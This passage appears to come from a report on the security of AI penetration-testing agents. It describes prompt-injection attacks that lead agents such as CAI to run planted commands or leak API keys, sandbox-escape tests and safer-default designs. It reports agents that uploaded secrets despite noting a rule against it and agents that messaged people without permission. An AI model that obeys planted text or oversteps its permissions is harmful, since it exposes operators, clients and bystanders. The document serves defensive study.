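Defenders also plant prompt injections. In October 2024, three research teams published ways to use them against AI attackers. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) used them to spot AI agents among the visitors to a honeypot, a decoy system that attracts attackers. *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats* (Heckel and Weller, 2024) used them to divert agents from their goals. Mantis, the system in *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (2024), could lead an agent to compromise its own operator's machine. A hobbyist's agent that strays out of scope could run into such a decoy.

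### Why planted text passes for evidence

Unlike an ordinary web assistant, a hacking agent has a reason to run a strange command that it finds on a page, because it is supposed to investigate strange things and its operator has usually told it to exploit any weakness. In an example from *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning, 2025), the agent CAI opened a page containing a disguised command, reported that it had found a vulnerability, and decoded the command to see what it did. The disguise made the text look more like a real finding. Running the command was then the obvious next step, although it would have given the page's owner control of the machine the agent was using.

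CAI already labeled web content with an instruction to treat it as data, but the attack still got past the label. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning think the model took the label as a sign that the content was trustworthy, though this is a guess about the model's reasoning. The model receives the operator's instructions and the target's text together, and nothing in its design forces it to follow only the operator's instructions.

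Warning an agent about malicious instructions may not stop it from following them. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) describes an agent that read web pages and could open files containing secrets. The user's prompt included such a warning. When the agent encountered planted instructions, it noted that uploading secrets was against the rules, then uploaded them anyway.

Planted material can work without addressing an AI. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) tested coding assistants on software projects that an attacker controlled. One project contained no text aimed at an AI and made a harmful script look like a normal part of using the software. Several assistants ran it, and none refused because of what the files contained. A hacking agent that downloads a target's source code or someone else's exploit runs a similar risk.

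### What an attacker could gain

The operator's API key for the model is often the easiest thing to steal. Many programs keep keys in environment variables, settings that a program normally passes to every command it starts. In one attack on CAI, the agent sent its environment variables, including a key, to the hostile server. A thief could run up charges on the account or use it to attack other people, and the provider might then suspend the operator.

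Halfway through a test, an agent may hold a list of unfixed flaws in the client's systems and several working passwords, which would save a criminal most of the work of breaking in.

An attacker who can make the agent run commands has a foothold wherever its tools run. Even in a well-isolated container, he has access to the current test and a network connection. He could also use the agent to attack someone else. The victim would see the attack coming from the operator's address, and the operator would need logs to show that she hadn't ordered it.

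A target can also mislead the agent without giving it any instructions. In *ATOBench*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) put a proxy in front of Juice Shop that changed some of its responses before the agent saw them. In 75 pairs of runs, agents using five different models looked for a flaw that lets visitors send commands to the site's database. When the responses were unaltered, 44% of runs ended in a properly supported finding, but none did when responses were altered, even though the flaw was still there and one way of confirming it remained open. The agents also took a median of 14 extra actions, which an operator would have to pay for. The effect was smaller for a different flaw, where success fell from 84% to 58.7%. A consultant whose agent met such a target might tell the client that a vulnerable site was safe.

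### The 2025 attack on CAI

Rynning, who works at Oracle, discovered the weakness in CAI and reported it. Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, which develops CAI. Together they tried 14 versions of the attack, ten times each. Every version worked at least once, which they report as 100% success, but 128 of the 140 attempts succeeded (91.4%). They also describe compromise in under 20 seconds, but the average in their results is 20.1 seconds, and the slowest type of attack took about 30. In their most detailed example, they stopped the agent just before it ran the final command.

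They then tested four layers of defence:

- a container for the agent's commands
- a filter that checks fetched pages for signs of injection
- a block on saving certain kinds of script
- a final check, using fixed rules and a model, on what enters and leaves the agent

With these in place, none of the 140 attempts succeeded. The average delay was 12.3 milliseconds, although the introduction puts it under 12. The introduction also puts the share of harmless content blocked by mistake below 0.1%, but the results include no measurement of it.

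The 0% result shows that the defences stop attacks their designers already knew about, but it is weak evidence that they would stop new ones, because the researchers tested the filters on the same 14 versions. CAI's earlier safeguards were switched on when those versions first got through, and Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning accept that each new model capability could open another way around the defences. Alias Robotics also had an interest in showing that it had fixed its product, though it did publish an embarrassing result. Against an unfamiliar attack, the container is probably the most dependable of the four layers, because it can limit the damage without recognising the attack.

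### Later tests with newer models

Later tests by other researchers can't confirm the 0% because they used different agents, but they show how newer models react. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) had five models, including Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, attack decoy servers. In 30 runs, the server contained a well-known injection with instructions to send the model's name to a particular address. No agent revealed its model's real name. In all 21 runs where the researchers could judge the agent's reaction, it identified the text as prompt injection while still attacking. Even so, the agents sent something, such as an empty message or a made-up name, to the planted address 27 times.

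That is much better than CAI's result, but the test was easier because the attack text was already public and the request was harmless. Some of the agents may have contacted the address only to probe it, as they would any other part of a target. Still, an operator can't assume that an agent will stay away from a trap it has recognised.

The agents were far less suspicious when the server asked for information in a routine form. In another 15 runs, the server required the model's name as a condition of access, and the agents gave the correct name in 14. The agent never treated the request as hostile during the attack in the nine runs that the researchers could judge. A model's name isn't much of a secret, but a hostile target could ask for a client's name in the same way, and a filter that looks for suspicious commands would find nothing to block. An operator's instructions can help if she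 thinks of the secret in advance. Agents told to give a false name did so in 92% of runs.

Hints can also help an agent recognise a decoy. *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) describes an agent that identified open-source honeypots in 97% of cases when its prompt listed their telltale signs, and in 19% without the list. Such a list would do little against a single comment planted on an honest client's website, because the site would show none of those signs.

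Some decoys now attack intruders. Pasquini and colleagues mention BlackSea, a system from June 2026 that takes control of an attacker's machine through booby-trapped files left on a honeypot. They note that this could count as hacking back, which limits who can use it. That limit wouldn't deter a criminal who sets a trap for penetration testers.

### Why safeguards built for chat fit badly

Dev and Nath argue that existing safeguards are designed for a chatbot that a person supervises, that handles each exchange separately, takes input from a trusted source, and produces only text. An autonomous hacking agent meets none of these conditions. A successful injection against a chatbot gives the user a bad answer, which they may notice, but a hacking agent's framework can turn that answer into a command while the operator is asleep.

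Malicious commands are also harder to filter out during a penetration test. A command that opens a connection to an unknown server is an obvious warning sign in a conversation about recipes, but hacking agents use such commands in legitimate work. A filter strict enough to stop every attack would also stop much of the test.

In a long run, a model might read planted text at step 10 and act on it at step 60. By then, the framework may have condensed the original page into a summary that no longer shows where the text came from. PentAGI condenses older messages automatically. It also stores successful approaches for later tests, so a planted instruction could in principle carry over from one client's test to another's. Dev and Nath call this memory poisoning.

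The survey also warns that agents in a team can pass an injection to one another. For example, PentAGI's executor might receive a harmful command in a plan from the developer agent and have no sign that the command came from the target's website. The survey classifies these risks but doesn't measure how often they occur.

### Two products that IBM's testers broke into

IBM researchers found several of these weaknesses in working products. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes their 2025 tests of two proprietary AI agents. Neither was a hacking agent, but both could run commands.

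The first product helped developers fix bugs in projects on GitHub. An attacker could put instructions in a bug report where the model would read them but a person looking at the normal page wouldn't see them. A developer then had to mark the report for the agent's attention, and the product's team treated this as consent to everything the agent did next. The product had a list of permitted commands, but some of them could start other programs. Once inside, the testers could connect to their own server and reach stored copies of other projects. The monitoring system raised no alarm because the activity came from a trusted internal service.

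The second product let users build their own agents. Its model identified some code as possibly unsafe but still wrote and ran it. The container did not limit outgoing traffic. It also kept data between sessions, so one user might have been able to see another's files.

Two tests can't show how common these faults are. But the products had gone through company reviews that a hobbyist's set-up never gets, and a hobbyist could easily make the same mistakes. Approval is also less reliable against an attacker than against an accident, because the attacker can influence what the approver sees.

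Eykholt and colleagues recommend treating all code that an agent runs as untrusted. Their advice includes isolating that code, limiting its outgoing traffic to named destinations, restricting each tool according to the task, and recording the agent's internal steps as well as its commands.

### The keys and findings an operator keeps

PentAGI keeps its keys for model providers and search services in one settings file, .env. If the operator uses Amazon's model service, the file may also contain AWS keys. A stolen search key is a nuisance, but a thief with a powerful AWS key could run up a bill like JertLinc's.

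PentAGI may keep records of a test outside its log of commands and output. According to its README, an optional knowledge graph captures the agents' responses and tool results, and another add-on analyses the model's activity. A consultant who deletes a client's results from one place may therefore leave copies in another.

How much a hijacked agent can steal depends on where its commands run. CAI's commands could read the key because it was in their environment. In PentAGI, the keys stay with the main service, so a hijacked worker probably can't read them unless it can access the Docker socket.

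### One setting and a published password

Every new copy of PentAGI has the same administrator email and password, which VXControl publishes in the README. By default, the control panel accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, so a stranger who knows the password can't reach the login page.

The README also explains how to open the panel to other machines. The operator changes the listening address from 127.0.0.1 to 0.0.0.0, restarts the containers and opens a port in the firewall. Neither these instructions nor the README's list of security settings to change after a manual installation mentions the password. PentAGI's separate installer guide does advise changing it immediately after the first login.

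Suppose a consultant runs PentAGI on a rented server to keep it off her home network. She wants to use the panel from her laptop, so she follows the steps above but forgets to change the default password. Anyone on the internet who finds the page can log in as administrator. An intruder could read her clients' results and start new attacks from her server at her expense. He could also create an access token that lasts up to three years, so she should revoke any tokens she doesn't recognize as well as change the password. If she ran PentAGI at home, her router would usually let only devices in the house reach the panel.

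Strangers look for exposed AI software. *OllamaDrama* (2026) cites an experiment called HIVE-AI, in which decoys imitating five AI services received 16,682 attack requests from 1,229 addresses in 20 days, or about 830 a day. None of the decoys imitated PentAGI, so the experiment doesn't show how soon an intruder would find its panel.

The consultant can use an SSH tunnel instead of opening the panel to the internet. The tunnel is an encrypted link that makes the panel available on her laptop while the server still accepts only local connections.

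The operator should change the panel's published password even if she keeps the panel local. Under Docker Desktop, a hijacked agent might be able to open the login page from inside its container and log in with that password.

RedAmon has no shared password, because its installer makes the operator create an administrator account. But it accepts passwords as short as four characters. A program making ten guesses a second could try all 456,976 combinations of four lowercase letters in about 13 hours if nothing slowed it down.

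### Limiting the loss when an injection succeeds

A firewall allowlist usually won't stop an agent from sending secrets to a hostile target, because the target is on the list. In the CAI test, the stolen key went to the same server that had planted the text, so a firewall that allowed the test would normally have allowed the theft too. The allowlist is still worth having to protect bystanders. To protect a secret from the target, the operator has to keep the secret out of the environment where the agent's commands run.

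If an operator has to keep a model API key where a hijacked agent could reach it, she can make the key less useful to a thief. She can create a separate key for each test, set a spending limit with the provider, and delete the key when the test ends. The provider's limit applies to anyone who uses the key, but a limit in the agent's own software doesn't. For example, ptai, a small hacking tool, stops at $10 per test by default, though only in the mode where it calls the model itself. That would stop a hijacked agent from wasting hundreds of dollars in a loop, but a thief who copied the key could use it without ptai.

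Client data needs similar separation. If a consultancy tests 12 clients a year from one PentAGI installation and never deletes anything, one hostile target could expose the findings of all 12. With a fresh virtual machine for each client, an intruder who takes over the machine gets only the current client's findings. The consultancy can move the finished report to encrypted storage elsewhere and then delete the machine. Deleting the machine also keeps any text planted in PentAGI's memory from affecting the next test.

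Any test accounts that a client provides should expire when the test ends, so that a password stolen during the test is soon worthless.

An operator who suspects an injection should disconnect the agent and revoke its keys before she investigates, because a thief can start using stolen keys within seconds. She should then save the logs and delete the container or virtual machine rather than clean it up, because she may not find everything the intruder changed.

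## Whether safer default settings would reduce the damage

Most of the precautions described so far require the operator to change something, such as turning off the Docker socket, building a firewall or setting a spending limit. A beginner may not know that any of these exist. Maintainers who shipped their frameworks with safer defaults would protect everyone who leaves the settings alone. The benefit depends on how many operators would keep those defaults and whether a hacking agent can still do its job under them.

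### How often people keep the settings they are given

The best figures on safer defaults come from Microsoft's business accounts. Multifactor authentication requires a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a code from a phone. Microsoft reported in 2023 that only 0.7% of its monthly users had used it in 2017, despite years of promotion. After the company made it free for every customer in 2018, the share rose to 1.8% over the next year. In 2019 Microsoft began switching it on by default for new customer organisations, and more than 80% left it on. From 2022 it did the same for existing organisations, and more than 94% kept it. By 2023 over 37% of users had it.

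The default doesn't explain all of the improvement, because the pandemic also changed how people worked and logged in. The 94% figure also makes the default look better than it should. Weinert (2022), in *Raising the Baseline Security for all Organizations in the World*, explains that Microsoft started with organisations that had never changed their security settings and weren't using the older login methods that the default blocks. But many of these organisations had no IT staff, so they resemble a hobbyist more than a large company does. Organisations with the default had 80% fewer compromises, though they may have differed from the rest in other ways.

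Microsoft runs its own service, so it could change existing customers' settings. The maintainers of a hacking framework can only change the defaults in future downloads, so databases that people install themselves are a closer precedent.

### What happened when databases became safer

MongoDB, a popular database program, used to accept connections from any network without a password by default. A user raised the problem in February 2012, and the developers took more than two years to change the default to accept connections only from the program's own computer. In July 2015, *It's the Data, Stupid!*, published by the device search engine Shodan, counted nearly 30,000 MongoDB databases that anyone on the internet could open. It also found that a version released that April still had the unsafe default, and suggested that cloud companies' ready-made images kept old versions in use.

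The number of open databases then rose, and in December 2015 Shodan's *It's Still the Data, Stupid!* reported at least 35,000. The five most common versions accounted for 11,304 of them, and more than a third of those (4,266) were running MongoDB 3.0, which had the safe default. Their owners had either changed the default or kept an old settings file when they upgraded. *The MongoDB hack and the importance of secure defaults* (Kadlec, 2017) reports that attackers hacked more than 28,000 public MongoDB installations in under three weeks and held the data to ransom.

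In *MongoDB Ransom Isn't Back*, Morag (2026) found 3,100 fully open servers among more than 200,000 visible ones in January 2026, about 91% fewer than in December 2015. Security Affairs' *The Hidden Ransomware Economy Running on Exposed Databases* gives a similar figure of 3,532 for 2026. The safer default probably helped, but a decade of attacks must also have driven out many careless owners, and the counts may not define "open" in the same way.

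Elasticsearch, another database program, required no password by default until version 8.0 came out in February 2022. *All your (data)base are belong to us* (van Liebergen, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) covers 60,427 database servers on which attackers had left ransom notes between May 2021 and April 2024. Of the Elasticsearch servers among them, 89% were running a version older than 8.0.

This is weaker evidence for the new default than it seems, because old versions were also far more common. In a random sample, only about 1,000 servers revealed their version, and 7.6% of those ran version 8. Its share of the victims was no lower, at 11%. The sample is probably misleading too, because a server that requires a password usually hides its version from strangers. Most of the safe version 8 servers may have been missing from it.

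A comparison with MySQL is more convincing evidence that safer defaults help. MySQL has long had stricter defaults than Elasticsearch, and it accounted for 30% of the victims while Elasticsearch accounted for 67%, even though scans find roughly a hundred times as many MySQL servers. Since 2010 MySQL has also included a script that sets strong passwords, but the owner has to run it. Of the MySQL victims, 98% had a version that included the script, so owners evidently often don't run it.

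### An attack on four general-purpose agents

The closest study of AI agents is *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (May 2026). Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues attacked four open-source agents that run on a user's own computer and can work with files, accounts and messages. OpenClaw is the best known. NemoClaw is Nvidia's wrapper for running OpenClaw inside a container, IronClaw is a security-first rewrite, and Nanobot is a deliberately small program.

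The researchers tried 16 attacks, up to three times each, on four agents that all used the same open-weight model, Qwen3.5. The attacks came through chat messages or malicious add-ons. Five of them tested the sandbox, for example by overwriting the agent's own program or reading stored passwords. The researchers used the recommended default settings where they could. Before each attack, they restored the agent's virtual machine to the same snapshot. A monitor in the kernel recorded whether the forbidden action had happened.

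| Agent | Sandbox during the test | Attacks that worked | Sandbox attacks that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | None, which is its default | 16 of 16 | 5 of 5 |
| NemoClaw | Around the whole agent | 11 of 16 | 1 of 5 |
| IronClaw | Around some of its tools | 7 of 12 | 1 of 5 |
| Nanobot | Switched on by the researchers | 7 of 15 | 0 of 5 |

The totals for IronClaw and Nanobot are lower because some attacks didn't apply to them. The most useful comparison is between OpenClaw and NemoClaw, because they are largely the same agent with and without a container. Nanobot got its perfect score with its sandbox on, but the developers leave the sandbox off by default because it works only on Linux, so ordinary users don't get that protection.

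The choice of model also mattered. When Pirch and colleagues repeated the attacks on OpenClaw with GPT-5.5, none of the five sandbox attacks worked, but five of the other 11 did. The researchers hadn't adapted the attacks to that model, so a determined attacker might do better. Still, with a strong model, a missing sandbox probably leads to harm less often than the table suggests.

A sandbox also did little to protect outsiders. All four agents messaged people they had no permission to contact, which is similar to a hacking agent attacking a bystander.

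### Three sandboxes that start closed

Some sandboxes for general-purpose agents already block nearly everything until the user allows it. Docker's *Default security posture* describes one that blocks outgoing connections except to destinations on a list. The agent can never reach the host's Docker, but it gets a private copy inside its own virtual machine. It can still access the user's current folder and delete anything there.

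The user chooses at the start how closed this sandbox is. Docker's *Local policy* lists three presets: Open, Balanced and Locked Down. Balanced permits code hosts, package managers and cloud services, which suits a programmer but gives a hacking agent too many ways to reach strangers. Locked Down allows almost no destinations at first and asks the user about each new one.

OpenClaw has an optional container mode that is stricter still. According to OpenClaw's *Docker backend*, the container has no network, no added privileges and a read-only system. OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* adds that the program does not share the Docker socket or common credential folders with the container. But another copy of OpenClaw's documentation shows that sandboxing was still off by default in July 2026, two months after the study.

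METR uses a system called Hawk to run tests of AI models, including hacking tests. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* says that an agent's sandbox can reach only the other parts of its own exercise unless someone lists more destinations. The sandbox never holds a key for the model. A trusted process outside the sandbox makes every request to the model and sends the agent's commands into the sandbox. Hawk runs on a cluster of servers, so a hobbyist is unlikely to install it, but its design would work on a laptop.

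A hacking agent could use some of these settings as they are, while others would stop it working.

| Setting | Sandbox that has it | Effect on a hacking agent |
|---|---|---|
| No access to the host's Docker | Docker, OpenClaw | Little loss, especially with a private copy of Docker |
| Model key kept outside | Docker, Hawk | None, if the framework calls the model from outside too |
| No credential folders | OpenClaw | None |
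| Only listed destinations | Docker, Hawk | Works once the target is on the list |
| No network | OpenClaw | Can't reach a target outside the container |
| No added privileges, read-only system | OpenClaw | Blocks fast port scans and new tools |
| No ping | Docker, some Hawk set-ups | Makes it harder to find devices |
| Read-only web requests | Hawk, for listed websites | Can open a login page but not submit the form |

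Docker's proxy adds the model key to each request as it leaves the sandbox, so a hijacked agent can't copy the key but may still be able to run up charges with it. Hawk is safer because it gives the agent no route to the model provider.

Some restrictions could mislead a hacking agent rather than stop it. In one of Hawk's set-ups, every port on every machine appears open to a port scan, because the proxy accepts each connection before reaching the target. An agent could spend hours attacking services that don't exist. METR advises using a different set-up for tasks that need more of the network. Strix would also have trouble in OpenClaw's container, because its agent uses sudo to become root, which the container forbids.

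### A safer default for hacking frameworks

A workable default would have to let the agent attack its target at full strength and reach almost nothing else. Five settings could achieve most of this.

The operator already types in a target, so the framework could use it to set proxy and firewall rules for where the agent may connect, without asking her anything else. The rules should name exact hosts, as Hawk's do for websites, because a wildcard would also let the agent reach a client's suppliers. The model provider would go on a separate list, and the agent would have read-only access to software registries.

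The maintainers would have to write these rules and test them on Linux, Mac and Windows. The operator would have almost nothing to set up, but might have to add exceptions for call-back tests and for outside scripts that a page needs. This default would have stopped Aikido's agents from following links to other sites. It would also have stopped Mythos 5's upload to PyPI and the attempt to get malicious code into an open-source project.

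A safer default would require operators to prove that they control the target before the first scan. The framework would create a random code, ask the operator to put it in a file on the target website or in the domain's DNS record, and refuse to start until it found the code. Companies that issue security certificates for websites already run similar checks automatically. The framework could skip this step for practice targets on the operator's own computer.

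A developer could publish the code on her own site in a few minutes, while a consultant might wait a day for her client to do it. The check would catch most mistyped addresses. It would also have prevented Opus 4.7's attack on the company with the matching name, because that company would never have published the code. Each hostname should have its own code, since a single record for the whole domain would also cover subdomains that suppliers run. A file on a shared server proves control of only one website, not the whole machine, so port scans should stay off there.

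Bug-bounty hunters would lose the most, because they can't put files on a company's server. Companies could publish codes on their bounty pages, but this would take years to spread. Until then the framework would need an exception for hunters, perhaps one that makes them enter the programme's address and exclusions. A dishonest or careless user could get through that, so it would be much weaker than real proof. Equipment such as printers would also need an exception.

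Safer defaults would keep the Docker socket and personal folders out of the agent's container. A single setting turns off the socket for PentAGI's workers, but the main service is harder to fix because it uses the socket to start them. An agent that needs its own containers could have a private copy of Docker inside a virtual machine, as in Docker's sandbox, though this would use some extra memory and disk space. None of the published accidents began with the socket, so the reason to remove it is the damage a takeover could do. The evidence for keeping personal folders out is clearer, since doing so would have saved the home directory that Claude Code deleted. When a test needs source code, the operator would have to choose which folder to share.

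On its first run, the framework could start **a practice target**, a vulnerable application in a container like the ones that come with RedAmon, and attack it. The exercise should be much shorter and cheaper than a full Shannon run. The operator would see what the agent does and could learn to stop it before anything valuable was at risk. This is the weakest of the five defaults. It would not clearly have prevented any of the published accidents, and experienced users would find it annoying, so they should be able to skip it.

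A hacking framework could stop each run after four hours by default, more than twice the length of a normal Shannon run. It would then save the logs before removing the worker and any temporary keys. The cloud version of Claude Code already shuts down each environment when the session ends, according to Anthropic's *How we approach security*, whereas Docker's sandbox stays in place until the user removes it.

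A default four-hour limit would have cut short the runs in all four incidents that Anthropic found, possibly before the harm, because each involved at least ten hours of work. It might also have reduced JertLinc's bill. If the charges had built up evenly over the 24 hours, four hours would have cost about $1,090 instead of $6,531, although the servers the agent had rented would have kept adding charges until someone shut them down. Long tests would need an extension, and interrupted ones might need cleaning up.

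These settings would have done little to protect PocketOS, because the hosting company that accepted the stray token would probably have been on the list of allowed destinations. They also wouldn't have helped the home lab's owner, who had put the whole lab in scope. A default that keeps the framework from collecting credentials by itself doesn't remove the ones an operator supplies.

### Whether operators would switch it off

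Some safer default settings would reduce the damage. UpGuard (2026) collected 18,470 Claude Code settings files that developers had left in public GitHub projects. People who publish such files may be less careful than most. 22.2% of the files allowed the agent to run any delete command without asking, and 21.3% allowed it to use curl, a common download tool, with any web address. Claude Code offers to add rules like these when a user keeps approving the same kind of action. Only 1.1% of the files contained a rule that forbade anything, which suggests that hardly anyone will tighten a framework's loose default settings.

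Database owners probably changed MongoDB's default because an application on another server can't use a database that accepts only local connections. Microsoft's customers could keep working after a slightly longer login. Operators of hacking agents are also likely to be more willing to change settings than an office with no IT staff. They would soon change a default that blocked all network access, because the agent couldn't attack anything. They would have much less reason to remove a list of allowed hosts that already included the target.

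When the list of allowed destinations blocks a connection the user needs, the easiest fix should be to approve only that destination. Docker's sandbox lets a user do this, but it also lets her allow all outgoing connections with one command. A hacking framework could offer only the first option while a test is running, and make the second expire when the run ends.

A safer default would be worthwhile even if many operators turned it off. If Shannon has 2,000 operators, as guessed earlier, and they adopted an optional safeguard at the rate Microsoft saw in 2018 and 2019, only 36 would use it. If the safeguard were on by default and half the operators turned it off, it would still protect 1,000.

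### Copies and old versions

A safer default is meant to prevent accidents. It won't stop attackers, who can use a copy without the restrictions. Most people who have accidents presumably install the official version, but some could install an unsafe copy. In three months of data, Morag found 763 container images on Docker Hub that undo MongoDB's safe default. Most had only a few hundred downloads and looked like personal experiments, but two projects had more than 15,000 each. A beginner who picks a popular copy of a hacking framework may never learn that its maintainer removed the destination list.

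Settings kept from older versions may be the bigger problem. An operator who updates PentAGI but keeps her .env file would keep its Docker socket setting, as some MongoDB owners seem to have done with their old settings. The new version could check for such settings when it starts and prompt her to confirm them. This would take the maintainers little work and would reach existing users, whom a change to the example file would miss.

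### False confidence in a sandbox

People may take more risks once they believe a sandbox protects them. Salerno and colleagues describe giving agents more freedom inside a sandbox and requiring approval only for actions outside it. That is sensible if the sandbox works, but small mistakes left a gap in two of the four agents Pirch and colleagues tested. OpenClaw's built-in security audit also missed dangerous code if the programmer had split it across two lines.

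A sandbox can also fail to start. If Claude Code's optional sandbox lacks a component it needs, the program by default shows a warning and runs commands without the sandbox, according to Anthropic. A user who has left the room won't see the warning. A hacking agent would be safer if it refused to run without its sandbox. That would shut out some people on unsupported computers, so its maintainers would need to offer them a virtual machine.

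Careful wording about a sandbox's limits helps a little. OpenClaw describes its sandbox as "not a perfect security boundary", which is more honest than PentAGI's promise of complete isolation. Operators would learn more if the framework tested the container before each run. It could try to open a forbidden address and read a forbidden file from inside the container, then stop if either attempt succeeded. Hawk has no automatic test of this kind, and METR tells users to inspect the settings themselves before a sensitive run. On a laptop, the test would take a few seconds and would catch a firewall that a beginner had turned off and forgotten about.

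## What software registries and code hosts can do

Maintainers choose a framework's default settings, but operators usually download it from a code host or registry, which could label it, restrict it or take it down. GitHub hosts the source code of most of these agents, and registries such as PyPI, Docker Hub and npm (for JavaScript packages) distribute ready-to-run versions. Both defenders and attackers can use hacking agents, and these services have quite different rules for such dual-use tools.

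### From the repository to the operator's laptop

Suppose the student who practised on Juice Shop wants to install Strix. She finds the code on GitHub, reads the README and installs the package from PyPI. When she first runs it, Docker downloads a container image for the agent's tools. The organisation that hosts the files could intervene at each stage.

| Stage | Who could act | What they could do | What they would miss |
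|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | GitHub or another code host | Show a warning, require a login, remove the project | Forks, and copies on other hosts |
| Package | PyPI or npm | Refuse an upload, show where it came from, withdraw a bad version | Installs that skip the registry |
| Container image | Docker Hub or another image registry | Label or remove the image | Images on the project's own server |
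| Installed program | The maintainers | Warn about an unsafe version at start-up | Copies without the check |

Some agents can be installed without a package registry. Strix's developers offer an installation script on their website, and PentAGI's developers offer an installer on theirs. An operator who uses either would not see a warning on PyPI. If the installer downloads files from GitHub, GitHub can still block access to them, but the developers can change the installer to download them from somewhere else.

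PyPI doesn't have enough staff to review every new project and refuse bad packages at upload. According to its report on the LiteLLM and Telnyx attacks (2026), people create 700 to 800 new projects there every day. At ten minutes each, 750 reviews would take 125 hours, a full working day for about 16 people. PyPI relies instead on outside researchers, who scan new uploads, and on users. Since 2024, anyone with an account has been able to report a project through a button on its page (PyPI, *Malware Reporting Evolved*, 2024). Popular hacking agents are few enough that a company could review them by hand.

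### The current rules on dual-use tools

GitHub, which has the most permissive rule, lets people publish code for research into vulnerabilities, malware and exploits, and assumes they mean well. It forbids them to use the platform "in direct support of unlawful attacks" that cause harm such as downtime or data loss, for example by delivering malicious programs to victims. GitHub therefore allows agents built for authorised testing, even if some criminals also download them.

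If abuse becomes very widespread, GitHub may restrict the copy of the code that attackers are using in a live campaign. It usually puts that copy behind a login and removes it only as a last resort. The restriction is temporary where possible, and the owner can appeal. GitHub also recommends, but doesn't require, a disclaimer and a contact address for abuse reports.

GitHub, which also owns npm, says npm is mainly for installing and running code "and not for research". It doesn't state the consequences, but a hacking agent on npm presumably has less protection than the same agent's source code on GitHub.

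PyPI's *Acceptable Use Policy* copies most of GitHub's rule but reverses the ending, so that its ban on supporting attacks expressly includes dual-use content, even for research and bug bounties. Read literally, that might exclude Strix. But the policy also keeps GitHub's definition of harm, which conflicts with the ban because it covers only abuse of content that had no dual-use purpose beforehand. PyPI openly hosts ptai and Zen-AI-Pentest, which suggests it reads the ban narrowly or rarely enforces it. The uncertainty still matters to a small maintainer because PyPI treats its enforcement decisions as permanent.

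Docker (2026) forbids users from distributing malware or uploading malicious content to Docker Hub. Its acceptable-use terms have no exception for security research, and Docker may remove anything it reasonably believes "poses risk to the Services or others". That gives Docker wide discretion to remove an agent that criminals have misused. Anyone can download from Docker Hub without an account, so a login requirement like GitHub's would be a noticeable change.

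ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* reproduces Hugging Face's policy as of May 2026, which restricts content designed to gain unauthorised access to systems and content that attempts to generate malicious code. An agent built for authorised tests could pass the first restriction, but the second is harder to satisfy because exploit code written for a legitimate test can look the same as a criminal's.

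### Research code and active attacks

GitHub's rule came out of a dispute in March 2021, when GitHub removed a demonstration of how to exploit ProxyLogon, a set of flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email server that attackers were exploiting at the time. Microsoft owns GitHub, and critics complained that exploits for other companies' products had stayed up. According to SecurityWeek, other experts pointed out that GitHub had removed some of those too.

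GitHub then proposed banning malware or exploits "in support of ongoing and active attacks". This wording worried researchers because they often study a flaw while attackers are using it. After a month of public comment, GitHub expressly permitted dual-use research and added the appeals process. GitHub's *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021) acknowledges that the earlier language could have seemed hostile to such research.

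GitHub's final rule depends on what people use the site for. A researcher may publish an exploit with an explanation of how it works. If an attacker programs hacked servers to fetch that file from GitHub, GitHub may cut off access to it.

GitHub's *A policy proposal on our approach to deepfake tools and responsible AI* (2024) restates much the same line and proposes a similar approach to deepfake software. But GitHub's enforcement is hard to predict. In May 2026 it banned Nightmare-Eclipse, a researcher who had published six Windows exploits without waiting for Microsoft to fix the flaws. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft's GitHub bans security researcher who posted zero-day Windows exploits* reports that GitHub gave no reason and that attackers were already using three of the exploits. The researcher had also threatened Microsoft, so GitHub may have acted because of the researcher's conduct rather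 than the code.

Nightmare-Eclipse moved the exploits to GitLab, which suspended the researcher's account there on 26 May, about three days after GitHub's ban, according to Cyber Security News' *GitLab Suspends Windows Exploit Researcher Nightmare-Eclipse After GitHub Ban* (2026). The code was already circulating by then.

GitHub has also restricted accounts with much less dangerous material. Indicator spoke to three people whose accounts GitHub had hidden from the public without warning. One said his page was basically a list of resources for online investigations. These reports give only the users' side, but a consultancy that keeps its tools on GitHub should have another copy elsewhere.

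### Villager on PyPI

Villager is a hacking agent that combines DeepSeek's models with the tools of Kali Linux, an operating system for penetration testers. A Chinese group called Cyberspike released it on PyPI on 23 July 2025. *Cyberspike Villager* (Regalado and Rousseau, 2025) reported 10,030 downloads by 11 September, and The Hacker News (2025) reported nearly 11,000 a few days later.

These numbers are a poor measure of how many people ran it. The 10,030 downloads over 50 days average about 200 a day, but Regalado and Rousseau saw only a little over 200 every three days during their investigation. Downloads must have been much more frequent in the first weeks, and automated services may explain part of that. PyPI's *Malware Distribution and Domain Abuse* (2024) attributes many of a malicious package's 116 downloads to mirrors, which copy new packages automatically.

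The evidence of misuse is thin. Regalado and Rousseau name no victim. They treat Villager's appearance on VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, as confirmation that attackers already use such tools. But researchers can upload files there too. Regalado and Rousseau also work for Straiker, which sells security products for AI agents.

The evidence about Villager's maker, Cyberspike, is stronger. An earlier Cyberspike product contained AsyncRAT, a well-known program for secretly controlling other people's computers, and could record keystrokes and take over webcams. Villager's containers also delete themselves and their logs after 24 hours. Regalado and Rousseau call this forensic evasion. It could also be routine cleanup, though it would leave an honest operator without the logs she needs after an accident.

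There is no public account of PyPI removing or labelling Villager. Removal would have stopped new installs from PyPI but not downloads of the container image, which Cyberspike hosted on its own server. PyPI would also have had to base the decision on the maker's history, since nobody had linked Villager to a particular attack.

### HexStrike AI on GitHub

HexStrike AI lets a language model operate many security tools. About a month after its release on GitHub, it had more than 1,800 stars and 400 forks, according to Daily Security Review's *Hackers Turn to HexStrike-AI to Accelerate Exploitation of N-Day Flaws*.

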